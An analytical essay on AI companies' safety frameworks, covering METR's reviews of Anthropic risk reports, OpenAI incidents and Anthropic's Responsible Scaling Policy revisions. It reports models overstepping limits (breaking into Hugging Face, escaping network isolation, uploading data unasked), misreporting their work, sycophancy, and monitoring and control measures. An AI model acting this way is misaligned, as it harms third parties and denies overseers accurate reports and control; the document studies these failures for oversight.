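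There is a little more evidence about OpenAI. METR asked it to confirm a list of assumptions for an evaluation of GPT-5, as it later did with Anthropic, and also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In 2025, OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to review how it had tested the risk of someone retraining its openly available gpt-oss models for harmful purposes. OpenAI reported that it had acted on about half of their recommendations. This suggests that outside criticism can improve testing methods at other companies too, but the experts were reviewing the method, not asking OpenAI to change a conclusion about risk.

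### What the reviewers could not verify

Reviewers of an AI company still have to trust much of what it tells them. For the pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, including that the company had not trained the model in a way that would hide its abilities. METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether their accounts agreed. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately, but METR interviewed only one employee before finishing its assessment. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. METR also could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, it had used to train Opus 4 than to train earlier models.

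Such checks would not reliably catch a company that set out to deceive its reviewers. There is no sign that Anthropic did, and it volunteered some unflattering information. For example, it told METR privately that its experiments on one sabotage test had methodological problems, and that a scan of its training tasks for dangerous incentives had failed to run on 4% of them. METR included this in a published review. It became slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors, which seems a fair response.

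Private answers also make it harder for readers to judge the outcome of a review. METR marked three of its objections to the original Opus 4.6 report as resolved after Anthropic gave it further information. Readers can't always see enough of that information to judge whether METR was right to do so.

Redactions seem to have been a smaller problem in the reviews of the sabotage reports. METR considered Anthropic's redactions to the pilot report reasonable. It found five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and thought that publishing any of them in full would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It disagreed mildly with how Anthropic labelled one of them and thought the company could safely have published part of another.

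Anthropic's power over the reviews deserves more concern. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's text, and it could also veto publication of the two reviews that METR conducted in early 2026. METR published both, and the only redaction reworded one minor issue to make it less revealing. But a company has little reason to veto a review that agrees with its conclusion. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact text but not veto publication.

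Members of Congress have raised a similar concern about METR's independent review of three cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked whether Anthropic would commit to publishing METR's full findings, and by what date. If Anthropic published only a summary, the public would again have to rely on the company's account of what METR found.

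Deadlines limit reviewers too. METR had about two months for the pilot, which allowed for several rounds of questions, but only two weeks between receiving the Opus 4.6 report and sending Anthropic a draft review. A reviewer can find a weak inference in two weeks, but may not have time to run an experiment to test the conclusion. That probably pushes reviews towards criticism that companies can answer by rewriting the report.

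### Who chooses the reviewer, and when

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly, and some of its staff gave informal feedback on early drafts of the pilot. This experience is useful because a new reviewer might not have noticed that Anthropic had dropped an assumption from its previous report. But METR might become used to Anthropic's way of framing the risk, or hesitate to damage a relationship that gives it unusual access. Changing reviewers every few reports would reduce both problems, but new reviewers would have less experience with Anthropic's reports.

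The internal Stress-Testing Team has even better access but is less independent, because Anthropic employs its members. Anthropic still shows the team the redacted parts of its risk reports and asks whether the redactions are appropriate. The company has also tried using its own AI model, Claude, as a reviewer. In a review included in the August 2026 report, Claude raised a concern about the company's evidence on misalignment. This may be an inexpensive way to find errors, but Claude can hardly give independent assurance about its own alignment.

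Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers exclude anyone with financial or close personal ties to the company, which addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest but not a reviewer's wish to be invited back.

Anthropic's recent statement that it has met its threshold for automated research appears to satisfy one of the two conditions for a compulsory external review. The other is that its leadership or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that the public report omits important information, so whether a review is required may now depend on how much the company leaves out of its next report. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition is met, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the Trust had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed part of that report anyway, so Anthropic evidently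 allows more outside review than its rules require, though it could stop at any time.

### Compliance reviews and legal audits

A compliance review, like the regular check on procedures that Anthropic has promised, would have caught only some of the faults in the survey of 16 employees. A reviewer with a checklist could confirm that Anthropic ran the survey and published its report on time. A reviewer who examined the original answers would probably notice that one answer was missing. But neither would necessarily object that the lowest option covered everything below 50%, because Anthropic's framework does not say how to write a survey. To find that fault, someone has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

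Compliance reviews still have the advantage of being harder for a company to dispute than METR's reviews. They cover questions that usually have a definite answer, such as whether the company published a report on time. When METR calls evidence inadequate, by contrast, Anthropic can reasonably reply that experts disagree.

The law can require companies to undergo review. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, and how much they help will depend on what auditors have to examine. If auditors check only whether developers follow their frameworks, a developer with a vague framework will find it easy to pass. If they also have to judge the evidence behind a risk conclusion, they will need technical staff and access to unreleased models, which few organisations have. Who pays the auditors will also matter. Companies generally pay their own financial auditors, which gives an auditor that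 wants to keep a client a reason to be lenient, so lawmakers have had to add rules against conflicts of interest.

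## Do test failures and incidents change frameworks more than arguments do?

When METR calls a company's evidence inadequate, the company can reply that experts disagree, but it is harder to dismiss an incident in which a model has broken into another company's computers. Cases from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 suggest that failed tests and incidents can change what companies do within days or weeks, but that they have changed the frameworks much less. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

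A company can respond to a finding by repairing the fault, delaying or cancelling a release, or changing a rule. Suppose testers get past a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. If engineers retrain the filter, this model becomes safer, but the next one may have a similar weakness. If executives hold the model back until the filter works, their decision covers only that model, and they may decide differently next time. If they adopt a rule that outside testers must attack every filter for a month before release, the finding affects all later models.

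Outside testing seems to lead mostly to repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of them led to engineering fixes. Anthropic has also fixed some of the weaknesses that outsiders found in its internal monitoring. A repair can carry over to later models if the company keeps testing for the same fault. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026, describes checking the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

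### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One likely cause was that OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

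According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of its expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI followed these results over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

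The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Testers may often feel that something is off when nothing is wrong, and OpenAI did not publish how often their hunches had been right before. But the numbers could not have shown whether the testers were right, because none of the launch tests measured sycophancy and users' approval is a poor way to detect flattery.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. On May 2, a week after the rollout, it announced a change to its launch reviews. Problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the user trials looked good. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop releases.

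This rule change was quick, but it did not alter the safety framework. OpenAI had updated its Preparedness Framework on April 15, nine days before the rollout began, and that version covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, not a model's personality.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's framework did affect GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

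On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold but that its strengthened safeguards were good enough for release. It began rolling the model out two days later, limiting the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The test results led to a delay partly because OpenAI had decided years before what such results should mean, so the arguments behind that decision also contributed to the delay.

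Four weeks later, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had improved in other ways, including giving up less often on hard tasks. Its persistence and its overstepping may be connected, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to exceed its permissions.

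The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update to let deception block a launch, although the company does not appear to have connected the two. It was also an easier decision than the one about GPT-4o, when testers had only an impression that something was wrong and the test results were good. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the problem showed up in the test results. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI would hold back a model because its testers felt uneasy.

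Shelving a planned release is the kind of sacrifice that criticism rarely produces, according to the absorption view. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then, and the same test results might not have stopped a launch a year earlier. The sacrifice was also smaller than it first appears, because OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an October 26 system card (the document that reports a model's safety tests) for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and the company later introduced GPT-6.1 Sol.

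### The Hugging Face breach

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of the models' cybersecurity abilities. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and was the first to raise the problem, disclosing it before OpenAI had established that its own models were responsible. OpenAI then reported that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that it had made both less likely to refuse cybersecurity tasks for the test.

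OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it had on its public products at the time. It later concluded from retrospective testing that those safeguards would have stopped the breach. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said nobody had turned on monitoring for the unreleased model because the company underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

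By August 18, about five weeks after the breach, OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks, tightened its network controls, and introduced monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, which is a lot for a company short of computing power to accept voluntarily.

OpenAI also based a new test on the breach. Its researchers took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and checked whether a model would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though OpenAI designed and graded the test itself. The result also covers only one model, and the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later showed that good behaviour does not automatically carry over to the next model.

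On September 20, a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order.

### New rules without a new framework

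OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework on August 18 and stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, Axios reported. That is plausible, given what its tests of Astra had just found. OpenAI also planned to involve outside organisations in the revision.

More than three months later, the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest. OpenAI has instead announced new requirements one at a time. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one of them, a disclosure procedure, and OpenAI's own posts *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) contain others. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

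| Date in 2026 | New requirement | What it leaves open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI must monitor all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. | OpenAI judges which models are that capable, and it underestimated the one that escaped. | The Next Web |
| September 16 | Any employee may flag a suspected incident. OpenAI will disclose straightforward cases within 6 business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. | Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. | Fried and Sabin |
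| September 28 | Staff should document the safety argument before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. | These are initial guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. | OpenAI |
| November 18 | A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Frontier training should have no live internet access. | The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but the post does not require it to. | OpenAI |

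These requirements apply to future models, so they go beyond repairs. The September procedure also helps dissenters, because an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

Still, a rule is weaker in a blog post than in a framework, because a company can quietly drop a practice it has described only in a post. The posts may also not be among the documents that California law requires OpenAI to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* would be a natural place to record what the company learned in July. The framework, which predates the breach, covers OpenAI's legal duties and has sections on responding to critical safety incidents and on updating the framework.

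Two other OpenAI documents from this period could be mistaken for the promised rewrite. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company updated its Model Spec on October 29. The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave and is not a policy on catastrophic risk. Around December 1, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes the proposal as a basis for shared industry standards. The proposal resembles a safety framework, but it doesn't yet bind anyone, including OpenAI.

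It is also unclear who is doing the rewriting. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### More access for outside assessors

The incidents also led OpenAI to give outside critics more access. In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The breach was probably not the only reason for the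 agreements, since OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact it had signed in September.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

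*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An employee's warning could therefore reach the public through Apollo, but not on the employee's word alone.

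### Anthropic's incidents

On July 30, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, going back to April. In mid-August, the company still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Then, on August 31, Anthropic disclosed in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

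Those halts were temporary and did not in themselves change Anthropic's framework. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, three weeks before the company disclosed the incidents, so it was probably not a response to them. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk partly because of the incidents. METR's earlier warning had not led to an increase.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic says it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. If so, a company can slow down without an incident forcing it to, though Anthropic may prefer people to see the delay as foresight.

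### Had anyone warned about the same weakness?

Some incidents reveal faults that nobody could have foreseen, while others cause harm that the company might have prevented by heeding an earlier warning. OpenAI's sycophancy problem is closer to the second case. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. None of this had become a test that a model had to pass before launch, and OpenAI brought that knowledge into its launch process only after a bad release.

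The warnings before the Hugging Face breach were more general. METR's pilot earlier in 2026 had pointed to possible rogue deployments inside OpenAI and other companies, and an outside critic had said that OpenAI's 2025 framework didn't adequately address the danger from models used internally. Neither warned specifically that OpenAI would test a highly capable model with reduced refusals and no monitoring. An employee may have done so, but there is no public evidence of it.

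OpenAI's own records contained more specific signs. On September 16, it disclosed six further incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In October and January, for example, models had uploaded data to public websites without asking the user. OpenAI partly blamed a lack of controls that would have caught such behaviour, so its staff may not have known about some of these cases until they went looking. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. If the experts are right, OpenAI needed ordinary security advice more than a new insight about AI.

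A lawsuit may reveal any staff warnings that OpenAI would not publish voluntarily. In November, California sued the company, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

Until then, any comparison between incidents and arguments is biased towards incidents. A breach at another company is hard to keep secret, but when an engineer persuades a manager to turn on monitoring before a test and so prevents an incident, there is no public record of it. The cases above therefore can't show that arguments rarely work. They do suggest that people can easily accept a general warning without acting on it, and that a specific failure makes a fix much harder to put off.

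Relying on incidents to improve frameworks would be dangerous for the risks that frameworks mainly address. By OpenAI's account, its models gained access to only limited private data at Hugging Face, so the company could learn from a breach that did little harm. But the first serious failure of a safeguard against biological weapons could be the catastrophe that the framework exists to prevent. For such risks, companies have to act on test results and arguments before an incident occurs.

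## How Anthropic's policy changed, and which criticisms it answered

Staff who had to apply Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seem to have prompted most of its revisions. Anthropic credits readers with prompting only one of them, a clarification. The largest revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, grew out of an objection from inside the company and made the policy less binding.

The table gives the main changes, with the reasons that Anthropic states in its changelog.

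| Version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | Where the change came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Run full evaluations at least every three months. | Run them at least every six months. | Frequent testing crowded out better testing. | Staff experience |
| 2.0 | Loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". | Consider lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones. | Not in the changelog | Probably competition |
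| 2.1 (March 2025) | Define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one. | Reconsider all thresholds after each upgrade of safeguards. | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. | No critic credited |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Defend model weights against most insiders. | Leave out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are a likelier danger. | No critic credited |
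| 3.0 (February 2026) | Do not train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. | Promise delays only in certain competitive situations. | A company that pauses alone may leave less careful ones in front. | An internal objection, and competition |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | An ambiguous threshold for automated research | Measure the pace of progress in capabilities. | The old wording had two readings. | Partly credited to readers |
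| 3.2 (April 2026) | Consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about outside reviewers. | The Trust must approve reviewers and can request reviews. | None given | Matches earlier criticism |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Act when models significantly help expert teams make novel weapons. | Act when models can replace world-leading specialists. | The new wording fits the threat better. | No critic credited |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Show complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. | Show them to at least 200 employees. | Some material is very sensitive, and the company is growing. | No critic credited |

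### The missed requirements of 2024

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported four shortfalls: the late evaluations, the replaced autonomy tests, the missing testing techniques, and tests in one domain that staff had not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

That margin was meant to stop a model from crossing a threshold between tests. Anthropic repeated its tests whenever a model's effective scale (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. A model that passed while still a sixfold increase away from the threshold could grow fourfold before the next test and remain below the threshold. But Anthropic found that it couldn't predict such a margin with confidence using its techniques, so its staff relied on past results and rough forecasts.

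Anthropic responded to one of the four shortfalls by starting to track which techniques its tests lacked. It responded to the other three by changing its rules. It doubled the interval between evaluations, replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, and required staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold instead of prescribing tests in advance. Each change is reasonable on its own. For example, a safety margin offers no protection if nobody can measure it. But Anthropic had assessed its own compliance and judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it then rewrote most of the rules it had failed to meet.

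The longer interval didn't produce tests that lasted. Sixteen months later, Anthropic was relying on the survey of 16 employees that METR criticised. Models were improving quickly, so the longer interval may still have been the right choice.

A footnote in version 2.0 also weakened the pledge to pause. According to GovAI, the original exception covered only extreme cases, such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The new exception said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The pledge therefore already depended on competitors' actions well before version 3.0.

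### The narrower insider threat

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, and changed a footnote in the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic's protections against theft of its model weights. The company activated that standard later that month.

The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new one excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasons that the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak than theft. This is plausible, but a single employee who leaked the weights could also give many people an unguarded model.

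Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at the time and later led the rewrite, recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover sophisticated insiders. He thinks Anthropic probably met this less strict requirement even without one of its main new controls, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

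The amendment resolved the ambiguity in favour of the easier reading just before Anthropic had to meet the standard. Anthropic had already clarified in October 2024 which attackers the standard covered, and in May it did not point to anything it had learned since, though a company might well discover an ambiguity when it checks each requirement before having to comply. Of all the revisions, this one looks most like a company adjusting a rule to fit what it could do. Anthropic now recommends that developers with highly automated research protect themselves even against malicious employees with the highest level of access, but it does not promise to do so itself.

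### What replaced the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and promised to delay its own work in only two situations.

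Anthropic makes a promise for each of two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can do so or loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their safeguards. Neither promise applies if even one of those competitors has not contained the risk.

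GovAI points out that Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not adopt similar ones, but now begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals adopt strong ones or if it has a clear lead. For example, security that could withstand attempted theft by a state is now a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, and an earlier reference to cyber operations, from Version 3.0 without explanation.

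The timing of version 3.0 is critics' best evidence that the old rules had begun to constrain Anthropic. Under version 2.2, a model would cross the lower threshold for automated research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to explain how it had dealt with the most pressing risks from misaligned models. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

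That sequence is less damning than it looks, because Anthropic had already agreed to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable models and published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day. Those reports covered much of what the old rule would have required, so Anthropic seems to have avoided a difficult judgment more than a large amount of work. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the higher thresholds, because crossing them could have meant stopping development.

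### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and began pushing for the new policy the next month. He reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who can propose revisions. His objection still took a year to become policy. An employee with a similar objection but no such access would presumably find it much harder to change the policy.

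Karnofsky thinks a public commitment works best when its goal is ambitious but achievable. His main example is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products and keep them cheap, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked. Many of these people had other priorities. Because the company had publicly committed to the goal, anyone whose decisions endangered it met resistance, and he doubts that Anthropic would otherwise have achieved the same protection.

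The goals for more capable models had the opposite effect. Staff generally understood them to require protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could try desperate projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline never came. Karnofsky also worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention from less glamorous security work that would help against many kinds of attack.

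Karnofsky's most important claim is that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict rule can distort the risk assessments it depends on.

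Version 3.0 therefore separates jobs that the old thresholds combined. The industry recommendations describe what would make AI safe, the risk reports describe how dangerous Anthropic's models are, and a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets the company's own goals. Missing a goal is meant to embarrass Anthropic, but it doesn't require the company to stop development.

### The replies

Some people who saw the new policy before publication asked why Anthropic could not keep the old one and use its exception when necessary. Karnofsky replies that staff would then have had two incompatible plans. He also expects that using the exception would alarm nobody, and that other companies would learn from it that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Critics can reasonably answer that companies would learn the same thing from Anthropic dropping the commitment in advance.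 METR's original proposal for such policies included a similar exception, but a company using it was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic kept part of that idea by promising to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant risks.

GovAI doubts that this would have the same effect as a pause. A company that stops work makes a sacrifice that shows it believes the danger is real, while one that reports a high risk and releases the model anyway is easier to ignore. GovAI was less troubled than other critics, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

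Staff at Anthropic also debated whether the Roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the old commitments. Karnofsky considers this an open question but is fairly optimistic that annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will be enough. The first results are mildly encouraging. Anthropic reached two goals by April and says it finished its automated red-teaming system in October, almost three months early, although it had been only moderately confident of succeeding. However, one of the April goals was merely to launch some research projects, and the company both chooses its goals and judges whether it has met them.

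One reader of Karnofsky's defence had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was more disappointed by his attitude to regulation, which the reader saw as avoiding responsibility. Karnofsky had written that the lack of interest in strict rules saddened him but was old news. He argues that regulators can at least learn from the rewrite that they cannot leave safety to the companies.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes a later exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among several reasons to doubt Anthropic, along with a separate compliance framework that contains no binding rules on internal use of models. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions, including strict biological filters, the delay of its model Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these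 decisions were expensive, but suspects that other considerations forced some of them. The decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices, but they don't answer the complaint that it no longer promises them in advance. Such promises matter to anyone who can't rely on its leaders' judgment in each case.

Anthropic has options between impossible promises and very flexible ones, though the dispute partly rests on the assumption that it doesn't. GovAI suggested commitments that Anthropic could easily make whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or Board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would require a defence against foreign governments or an indefinite pause. Version 3.4 includes neither commitment, and Karnofsky does not explain why in his argument.

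### The smaller revisions that followed

Besides clarifying the policy, version 3.1 appears to have weakened a rule about internal criticism. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would give comprehensive feedback on each risk report. By version 3.4, it promised only to ask for such feedback. The change most likely came in version 3.1, which revised the internal feedback rule without explanation. Anthropic may now hear from more employees, but it no longer promises that anyone separate from its authors will examine the report.

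Version 3.2, released later in April, strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role in outside reviews. This addresses GovAI's complaint that Anthropic was still largely "grading its own homework", with independent review required only under narrow conditions. GovAI may have influenced the change, but Karnofsky had already written in February that the threshold for required review should ideally be lower and that Anthropic might revise it soon. The Trust's power to request reviews is weaker than it sounds because the reviews can be private.

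In version 3.3, Anthropic broadened the range of weapons covered by its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but raised the level of help a model must provide to cross it. The old wording concerned weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and the new wording includes weapons that could do comparable damage. A model used to cross the threshold by significantly helping an expert team. Now it has to replace a scarce specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, through the whole process of designing and deploying a weapon. A model that makes experts much faster without replacing any of them might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

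### The threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in March 2025, merged it in February 2026, and revised the merged version in April and July.

To illustrate the July revision, suppose that an index of AI capabilities normally rises by 10 points a year. The easy improvements then run out, and the index would rise by only 5 points a year without AI tools. The tools double that pace, which brings it back to the usual 10. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out the acceleration. The threshold would be met if the index rose by 20 points in a year and AI was plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

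That is a sensible way to define runaway progress, but it makes the threshold less useful as an early warning. In the first case, half of all progress already depends on AI, and the pace would double as soon as the other obstacles went away. Anthropic attributes the revision to issues that "have come up in discussion" and does not say who raised them.

In November, Anthropic could probably have avoided declaring that it had met its own threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate depends on unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts it at about 1.7 before the latest of them, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that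 Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have argued that 1.9 was below the threshold of 2. But Zinner reports that Anthropic wrote in one amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the next that it had met it.

This fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more honest about risk when honesty does it less harm. It also fits the critics' complaint, since honesty now does Anthropic less harm only because the company removed the consequence. The higher of the two old research thresholds was very similar to the current one, so under version 2.2 the November determination would probably have required Anthropic to pause, slow down, or invoke its exception. Anthropic had dropped the pledge less than nine months before the determination.

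The narrower promise to delay might still apply, since it covers models past this threshold. But Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and OpenAI is openly trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Any of several rivals could also be close to having one without Anthropic knowing.

### Fewer readers for the complete risk reports

Since July, Anthropic has had to show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all cleared staff. Because this minimum is fixed, the share of employees who can check a report may fall as the company grows, for example from 10% of 2,000 employees to 4% of 5,000. Anthropic doesn't specify how it will choose the employees who see the reports.

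The company has a security problem, because a secret that thousands of people know is hard to keep. But it also relies on these employees to object if the public version leaves out important information, which can make an outside review compulsory. Employees can't judge whether a redaction matters if they don't know what was removed.

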